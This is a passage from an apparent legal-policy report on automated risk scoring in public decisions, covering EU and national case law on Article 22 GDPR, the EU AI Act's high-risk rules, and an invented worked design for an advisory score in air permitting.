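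Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reports that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. Before this case, she writes, companies had understood that a human step at the end kept them outside Article 22. Agencies often defend advisory scores the same way, by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

The court applied the three conditions to the score instead of the refusal, so it didn't have to decide how much the employee had contributed. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The second condition was then easy to meet, because SCHUFA's computers had produced the score automatically.

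The third condition was harder to meet because the bank, not the score itself, refuses the loan. The court relied on the German judges' finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score was insufficient. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the court concluded that the score played a determining role and significantly affected the applicant.

The court also found that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm compute the score and another act on it.

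The ruling left the German court to decide OQ's case. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, that court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse her and whether an exception applied. It had serious doubts about the most likely exception, a German statute that regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies create them.

Verfassungsblog points out that a scoring agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how its customers will use the score. The same score can be a decision at a bank that follows it automatically and only information at a bank that weighs it against other evidence. An environmental inspectorate that shared its scores with several permit offices could face the same problem. US credit-reporting law avoids it by requiring agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors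 that lowered it, whatever the score is later used for.

### Two permit offices under the same test

Suppose two offices license self-employed waste carriers and compute a risk score for each applicant. Office A refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a high score, and Office B refuses 30.

Office A looks much like the banks in SCHUFA. The court set no percentage, but 95 out of 100 fits any ordinary meaning of "almost all." A court might well find that the score is an automated decision, even if an official signs every refusal. Office B could point to the 70 high-scoring applicants it approved as evidence that its officials decide for themselves.

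Refusal rates alone can mislead, though. Suppose each office also runs a score-blind review of 100 similar high-scored files.

| Per 100 high-scored applicants | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the score visible | 95 | 30 |
| Refusals with the score hidden | 90 | 6 |
| Refusals the score probably added | 5 | 24 |
| Share of refusals due to the score | 5% | 80% |

Office A's score mostly identifies applicants whom officials would refuse anyway, perhaps because their files contain serious convictions for illegal dumping. Office B refuses far fewer people, but it would not have refused most of them without the score. Office B has the bigger problem if "draws strongly" refers to officials' reliance on the score, but Office A does if the phrase refers only to how often a bad score precedes a refusal.

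Reliance is the better reading, because Article 22 is meant to protect people from the risks of automated processing, and an official who would have refused the file anyway has not added to those risks. But in SCHUFA the court used the refusal rate as evidence of reliance, and most applicants will have no better evidence. A court could reasonably infer reliance from the rate and let Office A rebut that inference with its score-blind results.

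The court would also need to know whether Office B has a hidden threshold. If the 30 refused applicants are exactly the 30 who scored above 90, officials may be following the score strictly at the top of the range and ignoring it below. The court should compare refusals among applicants with low scores, check which documents officials opened, and see whether their reasons rest on facts about the applicant.

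The court should consider delays as well as refusals. If Office B sends all 100 high-scored applicants to a queue that takes 18 months, the score determines the wait even for the 70 who eventually get a license. A carrier who can't work during that time could argue that the delay affects them as significantly as a refusal.

### The Austrian employment service

The clearest application of SCHUFA to a public body comes from Austria. The public employment service, AMS, had developed a system called AMAS that estimated how likely a job seeker was to be in work for a given number of days within a set period. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health limitations, caring duties and previous career. It then sorted job seekers into groups with high, medium or low prospects, which advisers would use when planning support.

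AMS planned to require advisers to use the system from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned its use from that date unless AMS had a proper legal basis. The authority acknowledged that AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but feared that shorter consultations would lead them to adopt the computer's result routinely. A federal court overturned the ban that December, reasoning that training and guidelines ensured that advisers still made the decision.

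Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set that judgment aside two weeks after SCHUFA, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It held that the advisers' final say did not take the system outside Article 22, since the lender in SCHUFA also had the final say. The advisers' training might show that they did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive.

In SCHUFA, the gap in protection arose because one organization knew how the score was calculated and another issued the refusal. AMS developed its system and employed the advisers, so it could have explained both the score and the decision. The Austrian court still applied the SCHUFA test, extending it to a case where one organization controlled both. This suggests that a permit office cannot avoid the test by scoring applications in-house.

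The judges sent the case back without finding that AMAS was an automated decision, because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers would consider, how much weight those would carry, or how advisers were supposed to use the result. AMAS did not account for motivation, addiction, debt or housing, so an adviser who asked about these would have had information that the score lacked.

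The ruling also distinguished the authority to process data from the authority to automate decisions, which a permit office might easily confuse. The employment service's statute gave it enough authority to process job seekers' data, including some health data, when assessing their prospects, but evidently did not authorize automated decisions with the safeguards Article 22 requires. By the same reasoning, a permit law that lets an agency collect compliance histories would not by itself let the agency automatically grant or deny permits based on a score.

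On September 1, 2025, the federal court finally ruled for AMS. It found no breach of Article 22 because advisers kept meaningful authority to decide and could override the score, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules public employment service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) also reports that the advisers' authority was central to the ruling. By then, AMS had already had to delete all the system's data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively dead.

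The ban had effectively shut the system down, so the court judged a planned process without years of compulsory use to examine. Polish counselors also had the power to change a profile but almost never used it. The 2025 ruling is therefore useful to an agency designing a new process, but an office with several years of decisions should expect a court to ask what its staff actually did.

### What an explanation must contain

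If a score counts as an automated decision, the person it affects can demand an explanation. The leading case on what counts as an explanation began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting." The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

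An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the firm had said enough. CK sued again. A court-appointed expert recommended that the firm disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of the firm's scores for the six months before and after hers, so she could check the firm's answer.

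In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm must explain to CK, concisely and in terms she can understand, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this duty, and the system's complexity does not excuse the firm from it. If the profile that led to the refusal differed from the one sent to CK, the firm must also explain the difference.

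The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For a waste carrier, the office might write: "Your score was 74. Two late vehicle inspections added 19 points. Without them your score would have been 55, below the threshold of 60." This is much more useful to the carrier than a copy of the model's code, because the carrier can check the inspection dates and see whether correcting them would matter.

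The office chooses which change such an explanation describes, though changing a different fact, or making two small changes together, might also have brought the score below 60. The explanation also covers only the score, so an official who refused the carrier because of an unsafe depot still has to give that reason. To explain what it actually applied, the office must also have kept the inputs and the model version it used that day.

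The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected trade secrecy as a complete defense. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that authority or court balances the interests involved. It then decides how much the applicant may see, so the decision does not rest with the firm or its contractor. The Court of Justice also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

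A later Austrian ruling makes the right harder to use. A man had asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could cause such a company to automatically refuse payment by installments or invoice, and it upheld an order requiring an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned this in June because the possibility that someone had used the score was not enough, and the lower court had not identified a specific decision about the man or its effect on him.

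Applicants may therefore need the explanation to prove that an official relied on the score, but have to prove that reliance to get the explanation. The ordinary right of access helps because people can request their personal data, including a profile an organization has generated, without first proving that there was an automated decision. An applicant could use it to get the score, then compare its date with the date and wording of the refusal. The office's own records would still be needed to prove how much the official relied on the score.

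### Loomis and the written warnings

In the Wisconsin case, prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and all of them put him at high risk. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

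In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the scores violated due process because the vendor kept its method secret, the predictions were based on groups and not on him, and the tool took sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers and public records used as inputs. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

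The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who considers the scores must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Presentence reports must also include warnings that the vendor does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores rest on group data, that studies have raised questions about bias against minority offenders, and that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population.

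Under SCHUFA, a reviewing court examines what usually happens after a bad score, while under Loomis it examines mainly what the judge said in one case. A judge who followed the score in 95 of 100 cases could satisfy Loomis each time by citing the offender's record and the seriousness of the crime. Those reasons might be an honest account, or the score might have influenced how serious the record seemed, and a court cannot tell which from the reasons given in a single case.

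An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more skeptical. The warnings do not indicate how strong the criticisms of the tool are, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount a score. Judges may also lack the training to evaluate the tool, and they face pressure to use it from people who consider data-based sentencing good practice.

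The wording is also weak because it is the same in every file. Suppose a tool is wrong about 30 of 100 people it rates high-risk. A warning that the tool makes mistakes does not help the judge find those 30. If the judge trusts all 100 scores a little less, some of the 70 correct ones lose influence too. Specific information is more useful, such as a note that the score counts an arrest that ended in acquittal.

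The warnings still help defense lawyers see what to challenge, and they alert judges who might otherwise mistake a precise-looking score for a fact about the defendant. A permit office could test whether such a warning changes decisions by adding it to a random half of its high-scored files and comparing the refusal rates. If officials refuse 40% of the files with the warning and 41% of those without it, the warning has little effect, and the office should not cite it as a safeguard.

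The duty to explain independent factors is stronger, because an appeal court can check those factors against the record. A permit office could adopt it by requiring officials to give reasons that would support the refusal without the score. This would expose refusals based on the score alone, but not cases where an official found other reasons only by looking for them because the score was high.

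### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but SCHUFA was decided later and does not bind UK courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

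The new UK test focuses on the person's contribution to the final decision, whereas SCHUFA focuses on the score's influence, so they can produce different answers for the same office. An official who spends an hour reading each file and agrees with the score's recommendation to refuse in 95 of 100 cases is probably meaningfully involved under the UK test. In the EU, the same score might still count as a decision because 95 refusals followed it. An official who accepts every recommendation without opening the file would probably fail the UK test, even if the recommendations were usually right.

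The UK has also replaced the general prohibition with permission, except for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information, which remain more tightly restricted. An organization can let software make other significant decisions if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Under these rules, an office could lawfully refuse a license automatically and review the refusal only after the applicant objects. Some people in Michigan never saw their notices, which is a good reason to review refusals before they take effect.

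The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. It would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed and make it easier to rely on the exception for contracts. That exception matters more to banks than to permit offices. The proposal has no legal effect unless the EU's legislators adopt it, and in June 2026 the Austrian court was still applying the original wording.

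### Companies and the limits of data protection law

Most applicants for environmental permits are companies, and the GDPR does not protect them. It defines profiling as the evaluation of a natural person, meaning a human being, and Article 22 gives its rights to the person whose data an organization processes. Suppose a self-employed carpenter and a limited company each own a furniture workshop with the same paint-spraying equipment and late reports, and the same software gives them the same risk score. Only the carpenter can invoke Article 22 and the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

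If the company's score includes its director's convictions, the director may have rights over that personal data and could have an error corrected. But the refusal is addressed to the company, so the director might struggle to show that the score amounted to a decision about them personally. The EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems, with its own limits on who can use it.

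A company therefore has to rely mainly on administrative law, including its rights to notice, to reasons and to a decision based on the record. These rights can be powerful, but the company usually has to show that the official's reasons or procedure were defective, whereas under Article 22 a decisive score is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Chinook cases in Canada showed how difficult it is to show such a defect when the file omits what was on the official's screen.

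An English legal doctrine comes closer to the SCHUFA argument. An authority with discretion may adopt a policy, but it must not apply the policy so rigidly that it stops exercising discretion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company challenged a government rule against paying grants for items costing less than £25, which excluded its gas cylinders because they cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the rule because officials had been willing to listen to arguments for an exception.

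A score threshold could face the same challenge. If an office normally refuses companies that score above 80 but considers evidence that a particular plant has fixed its problems, its policy is probably lawful under this doctrine. If 60 companies have submitted such evidence and the office has never changed a result, the next company has a much better argument that officials aren't actually considering it. To show this, the company would need the office's records of those 60 cases, including what each company sent and who read it.

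## Logging, oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires agencies to keep some of the records such a company would need, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A risk score for environmental permits is usually not in that class.

### Which systems count as high-risk

To fall under the Act, a tool must first be an AI system, meaning it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A recital (an explanatory note at the start of an EU law) excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. California's points formula is therefore probably outside the Act, while a trained model like EPA's would be an AI system. Michigan's MiDAS is harder to classify. It followed fixed rules, but the Act can cover expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded.

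An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including public benefits, employment, law enforcement and migration. The second applies to certain products, and safety components of products, that need an outside safety check under EU law. Environmental permitting is not on the Annex III list, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat that list as exhaustive unless the Commission formally amends it.

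The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. One recital uses risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of bias in AI systems outside the high-risk class. The amendment lets agencies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct such bias, but it does not require them to look for bias.

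The Commission does not consider an official's involvement when deciding whether a use is on the high-risk list, because that involvement does not change what the system is for. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, concludes that there is no "human-in-the-loop exemption." An agency therefore can't take a benefits score out of the high-risk class by having an official sign every refusal, and a factory's permit score stays outside the class even if officials follow it every time. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the outcome can depend on how heavily officials rely on a score.

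### A factory, a farmer and a household

Suppose an environment agency uses three trained models. One predicts whether a factory owned by a limited company will exceed its emission limits. This model does not fit any use listed in Annex III. The entry on public benefits covers only natural persons, and the Commission's examples exclude a tool that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement.

The Omnibus counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so neighbors might argue that the definition covers a permit risk score, since a wrongly low score for a leaking plant endangers their health. But the component must also belong to a regulated product or help run certain infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A water company's software for predicting sewage overflows into drinking water could qualify,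 but the agency's score for the same company's permit would not, because the agency doesn't use it to run the waterworks.

The second model scores a sole-trader farmer who wants a permit for a larger pig unit. The European Commission treats sole traders as natural persons even in their business activities. Yet in one of its examples, a credit score for an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. These positions are hard to reconcile for a farm that has no legal existence apart from the farmer.

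The farmer's status makes little difference here, because Annex III doesn't cover permits for people either. One of its headings mentions "access to self-employment," but the uses listed under it concern recruiting and managing workers. This could change if the agency also investigates environmental crime and uses the score to judge whether the farmer is likely to offend. Annex III covers some uses of that kind, and the Act bans predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone. For an ordinary permit score, the GDPR is more likely to help the farmer.

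The third model identifies likely fraud among households applying for help with heating bills. The Commission counts benefits that help people get energy as essential public benefits, so this model is high-risk. This is true even if it only flags applications for a caseworker, because a flag can lead to more scrutiny, delay or refusal. A system that ranks eligible households by urgency is also high-risk because it affects when they get help, but a system that only assigns applications to caseworkers is not.

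The Commission's approach to benefits therefore covers extra burdens that can give a score the effect of a decision, even without a formal refusal. The factory and the farmer could face the same delays but would not have the same protection under the Act.

### Minor tasks and the profiling exception

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk rules under Article 6(3) if it does one of four things:

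- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider (the organization that develops the system or supplies it under its own name) judges whether one of these conditions applies. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. A tool that translates applications or detects duplicates may qualify. Scoring or ranking information relevant to the decision goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and evaluating a particular case goes beyond preparing for the assessment.

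The same distinction applies to search tools. A system that points caseworkers to the relevant legislation may be preparatory, and England's guidance assistant for permit officers works similarly. A chatbot that tells a caseworker how the law applies to a particular applicant for care benefits is high-risk.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling. The heating-aid model profiles people, so the agency can't exempt it by calling it preparatory. In one of the Commission's examples, customs officers assess a shipment's risk from its contents, route and payment method, which is not profiling. A factory score based only on emissions records is similar, though adding a director's convictions could turn it into profiling.

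An AI system whose use is listed in Annex III cannot be exempted from high-risk status if it profiles people, but profiling does not make a system high-risk if its use is not listed. The farmer's score may well profile the farmer and still not be high-risk.

### Duties for the heating-aid model

The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer, the organization that uses the system. An agency has both sets of duties if it builds its own model or starts using a general-purpose tool to assess benefit claims.

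| Duty | What the Act requires | For the heating-aid model |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs (Article 12) | The system can record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | Record each scoring run, the model version and any errors |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias | Let a caseworker dismiss a flag, and explain which households the model often misjudges |
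| Assigned staff (Article 26) | The deployer chooses overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Name the caseworkers and give them time to check the flags |
| Log retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | Set a period that covers late appeals |
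| Notice (Article 26) | The deployer tells people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them | Put the notice on the application form |
| Explanation (Article 86) | On request, the deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | State what the flag was and why the caseworker refused help |

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only awareness of the bias. The agency could train its caseworkers and put a warning on the screen without ever learning whether they follow wrong flags. The article doesn't require the agency to count overrides or to have cases reviewed by someone who hasn't seen the score.

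The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output. A refused household would not have to show that the caseworker merely followed the score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

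### What the logs can leave out

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for a benefits model, so its log need not record who saw the score, what else that person read, whether they disagreed with the score or why they decided as they did.

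Suppose the heating-aid log records that the model gave an application a score of 81 at 14:02 and sent it to the fraud queue. Three days later, a caseworker refuses the application. The log may satisfy Article 12, but it doesn't record whether the caseworker checked the household's bank statement or just accepted the flag.

The caseworker must record their reasons in the case file, a duty that comes mainly from national administrative law. The agency will need those reasons to answer a request under Article 86, because the score alone cannot explain the main elements of the caseworker's decision. The agency should therefore link each log entry to the case file from the start.

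### Six months of logs and a ten-year permit

Agencies must keep logs for at least six months. A longer period is often necessary because the Act requires one that suits the system's purpose, and national law may also require it. Data protection law limits retention, since agencies may keep personal data only as long as they need it. An agency should be able to justify the period it chooses, and deleting logs while people can still contest the permit decision would be hard to justify.

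In Michigan, a federal court relied on the MiDAS log in December 2020, more than five years after the automatic fraud findings had stopped. The court could not have done so if the agency had deleted each entry after six months.

Most environmental permit scores fall outside the Act, but a permit office might still adopt six months as a convenient standard for keeping logs. Suppose it issues a ten-year permit in March 2028 and, because of a high score, requires extra monitoring that costs the factory €20,000 a year. It deletes the log that September. In March 2031, after spending €60,000 on the monitoring, the factory's owner discovers that the agency's database attributes another site's violations to the factory. Without the log, nobody can confirm whether the model used the wrong data.

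Article 18 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the logs are deleted after six months, an auditor in year seven could study how the model worked but could not find out what score it gave a particular applicant.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The main high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for products and safety components. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 and 86.

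Article 86 is not in the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But the rule that defines high-risk systems is in that chapter, so a household that asks for an explanation now will probably face the objection that no system is legally high-risk yet.

Systems already in use before the new dates come under the Act only after a significant change in design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An agency that launches its heating-aid model in November 2027 and does not change the design could avoid these duties for 32 months after they begin for new systems.

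Providers and deployers of any AI system, including the factory score, must already support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the ability to understand and use AI. The Omnibus softened this duty by adding that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for anyone.

Guidance on the high-risk duties is also late. The Commission published its draft on classification on May 19, 2026, more than three months after the expected date, and even the final version will not bind courts. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, found no formal timetable for adoption. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, forecasts a final version by the end of the year.

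The draft covers only classification, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the duties. The Omnibus requires those guidelines to cover Article 26 as well as the articles on logging and oversight. The EU's legislators gave delayed technical standards as one reason for postponing the duties. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. An agency that buys a system before these texts are ready should specify in its contract what the system must log.

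### The incentive to call a tool preparatory

Providers can "self-declare" that a listed system is not high-risk, as the law firm Freshfields puts it. A successful declaration removes the duties on logging, oversight and notice, along with the right to an explanation. An agency that builds its own tools therefore has a strong reason to call them preparatory, and applicants may never learn about this classification or that they could dispute it.

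The provider must still write an assessment and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can demand the assessment, but applicants have no similar right. The Omnibus removed the provider's short summary of its grounds from the database entry, so applicants and other outsiders can see which condition the provider claimed but not why.

The exemption can be defended because it spares tools that hardly affect anyone. Requiring the full set of safeguards for software that translates a form or renames a file would cost money and protect few applicants. Regulators can reclassify a system and fine a provider that mislabeled it to avoid the rules. The European Commission would also assess connected tools together, so an agency couldn't gain the exemption by splitting a scoring system into supposedly minor parts.

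The reply is convincing for risk scores about people, because the profiling exception leaves almost no room to mislabel them. It is weaker for tools that influence a case without scoring anyone. The Commission would exempt software that summarizes medical reports for a benefits decision if the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports. Elsewhere it says that a provider can't exempt a system simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. If a busy caseworker reads only the summary and it omits a relapse, the review that justified the exemption will not have happened.

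The draft is also too lenient on completeness checks. It suggests that a tool that flags incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants could count as performing a narrow procedural task. If the software fails to detect an attachment and a household's heating-aid form is returned in December, the household may spend weeks in the cold. The Commission could limit this example to tools that warn people before they submit a form and let them submit it anyway, as South Carolina's permit checker will.

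## A worked design for an advisory score in air permitting

The EU's AI Act leaves most permit scores for factories outside its high-risk rules, and the US federal memo on high-impact AI does not bind state offices. A state air-permit office that wants a risk score therefore has to design most of its own safeguards. This section illustrates one such design by following a permit renewal through an office. The people, factory and model are invented, but the permit rules are real federal rules.

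A furniture factory with paint-spraying lines applies to renew its permit, and a trained model gives it a score of 0.82. The score is meant to estimate the chance that the factory will commit a serious violation within two years. The permitting office flags every facility that scores 0.60 or more. Under the office's written policy, the permit writer must check a flagged facility's full compliance history, and the flag has no other effect.

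### From application to signature

The factory's permit expires on June 30, 2027, and its renewal application arrives on December 1, 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) counts a renewal application as timely if it arrives at least six months before the permit expires, unless the state's program sets a longer period. An intake clerk opens the case. The office finds nothing missing and requests no further information, so a timer marks the application complete after 60 days.

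That night, the scoring service reads the factory's compliance records and writes 0.82 into a table of scores. It changes nothing in the case file. The clerk, who cannot see the score, assigns cases in order of arrival and gives this one to a permit writer, Ana Ruiz.

By March 9, Ruiz has read the application, the latest stack test and an inspector's report from November. She must record a first view before the software shows her the score. She writes that the office should renew the permit but require weekly readings of the filter pressure in spray booth 3, because the inspector found that six weeks of readings were missing. The software locks this entry and then displays the score. The main factors in the score are two late monitoring reports and a coating violation in 2024.

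Ruiz looks up the two reports in the state's records, which confirm the late dates. She adds a second condition requiring the factory to report its monitoring results every quarter instead of every six months. The permit manager, Paul Doyle, approves the draft. On April 5 the office sends it to the factory with a notice about the score and opens a 30-day public comment period.

The factory replies that it tried to file both reports on time but the state's reporting website was down, and it attaches the help desk's emails. A data steward, who has no part in the permit decision, corrects the dates. The service computes a new score of 0.20 and stores it beside the old one. Ruiz drops the quarterly reports and keeps the weekly readings. EPA raises no objection, and Doyle signs the renewed permit on July 12, 2027. The old permit's term has ended by then, but the factory could lawfully keep operating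 because it had filed a timely and complete application.

A named official, a document and a sensible reason supported the quarterly condition, but it was wrong because the score and the state's records contained the same mistake. The file also shows that the score probably prompted the condition, since Ruiz had not proposed it before she saw the score.

### Who or what may change the file

The scoring service has its own database account, which can read a fixed list of compliance records and add rows to the score table. The account cannot write to the table that holds each case's status, so a model fault that produces a wrong score cannot deny anyone a permit.

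The database also rejects any new adverse status unless it comes from a named official's own login and includes a legal ground, at least one piece of evidence other than the score, and written reasons. This check belongs in the database because a script or bulk update could bypass a check that exists only in the user interface.

Only the review screen can read the score table. The systems that send letters, set deadlines and calculate fees have no access to it, so nobody can program them to act on a score. The ban also has to cover fields computed from the score. If a "priority" column were set to 1 whenever a score passed 0.60, a mail program could use it to send short deadlines only to flagged firms.

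| Status change | Who or what may make it | What the system requires |
|---|---|---|
| Received to complete | A permit writer, or a timer after 60 days of silence | Nothing more |
| Received to incomplete | A permit writer | The missing item, the rule that requires it, evidence and reasons |
| Complete to in review | The intake clerk, in order of arrival | The name of the permit writer |
| In review to information requested | A permit writer | The item, the reason for needing it, a deadline and proof of delivery |
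| In review to draft permit | A permit writer | The legal and factual basis for each condition |
| In review to draft with a stricter condition | A permit writer, with the manager's approval | A legal ground, evidence other than the score, and reasons |
| In review to proposed refusal | A permit writer, with the manager's approval | The same, and a notice to the applicant |
| Proposed refusal to refused | The permit manager | Proof that the notice arrived, an answer to any reply, and final reasons |
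| Draft permit to issued | The permit manager | Answers to comments and no EPA objection |
| Issued to reopened | The permit manager | A legal ground, evidence, reasons and 30 days' notice |

The system rejects every change that is not in the table. No timer can move a case to an adverse status, though a timer can remind an official that a deadline is close. Canada's rule that software may make findings only in a visa applicant's favor follows the same idea.

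Under federal law, an applicant that misses a written deadline still loses the protection it has while its application is pending, whatever status the software shows. The office can't prevent that with a database rule, but it can require an official to set each deadline, confirm that the request arrived and decide whether to extend the deadline before it passes. The applicant is better protected if the office is late. For permits under EPA's own program, eCFR provides that the old permit does not expire until the agency has granted or denied a timely, complete renewal application.

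Stricter monitoring needs special attention because an office can impose it without most of the usual procedure. The eCFR's *Permit issuance, renewal, reopenings, and revisions* classifies a change that requires more frequent monitoring or reporting as an "administrative permit amendment," as it does the correction of a typing error, and an office can make such an amendment without notifying the public. If the design's safeguards covered only refusals, officials could respond to high scores by requiring costly monitoring, and hardly anyone else would notice.

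Before launch, the office should attempt every forbidden change on a test copy of the system and keep the results. Even a system that passes can check only that an official has filled in the fields, not whether the evidence supports the reasons, so the manager still has to read them.

### What the model and the official must explain

The software shows the model's explanation beside the score. The official's two entries go into the same file.

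| Field | Who fills it in | Entry for the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Main factors | Scoring service | Starting point 0.10; two late reports, +0.36; coating violation in 2024, +0.36 |
| Data dates | Scoring service | Compliance records up to January 29, 2027 |
| Uncertainty | Scoring service | Of 22 past facilities with scores from 0.75 to 0.90, 11 committed a serious violation within two years |
| Known limits | Model team | Few furniture plants in the training data; no filter-pressure records |
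| First view | Ruiz, before seeing the score | Renew, with weekly filter readings in booth 3 |
| Final reasons | Ruiz, after the factory's reply | Weekly readings needed to assure compliance with the coating limit; reports were not late; disagrees that the risk is high |

The uncertainty entry matters because readers could mistake a score of 0.82 for an 82% chance of a violation. Among 22 similar past facilities, 50% had violations, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

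The list of factors can also mislead readers about how much a correction would change the score. Suppose the model gives 0.10 to a factory with no late reports and no violation, 0.20 to a factory with only one of these problems, and 0.82 to a factory with both. The late reports add 0.10 if we count them first and 0.62 if we count them after the violation. A common method averages the two and reports 0.36. Ruiz might subtract this from 0.82 and conclude that the score would be 0.46 without the late reports, but it fell to 0.20 when the data steward corrected the dates. An applicant who wants to know the effect of a correction needs a recalculated score.

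A factor can also raise a score without being a cause of violations. A model might score a plant higher because inspectors have visited it three times, even if they visited that often only because the district has more inspectors. Bad data can't be spotted from the list either. Before the correction, the two late reports looked as convincing as real ones would have.

Ruiz would have had to write final reasons whether or not she agreed with the score. This goes beyond a similar federal rule for air permits, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Permit review by EPA and affected States*. An office that rejects a neighboring state's recommendation must explain why in writing, but the passage doesn't require an explanation for accepting one. If the office applied that rule to scores, agreeing would again be easier than disagreeing, as it was for Poland's job counselors.

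An auditor can compare the first view with the final decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. At that rate, the score would change about nine decisions among 135 flagged files. The comparison is imperfect because people may be reluctant to abandon a view they have put in writing, or may write something vague if they know a score is coming. The office can discourage vagueness by requiring a choice (renew, renew with changes or refuse) and a reference to at least one document.

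### The notice to the applicant

The office sends the notice with the draft permit, while the factory can still change the result.

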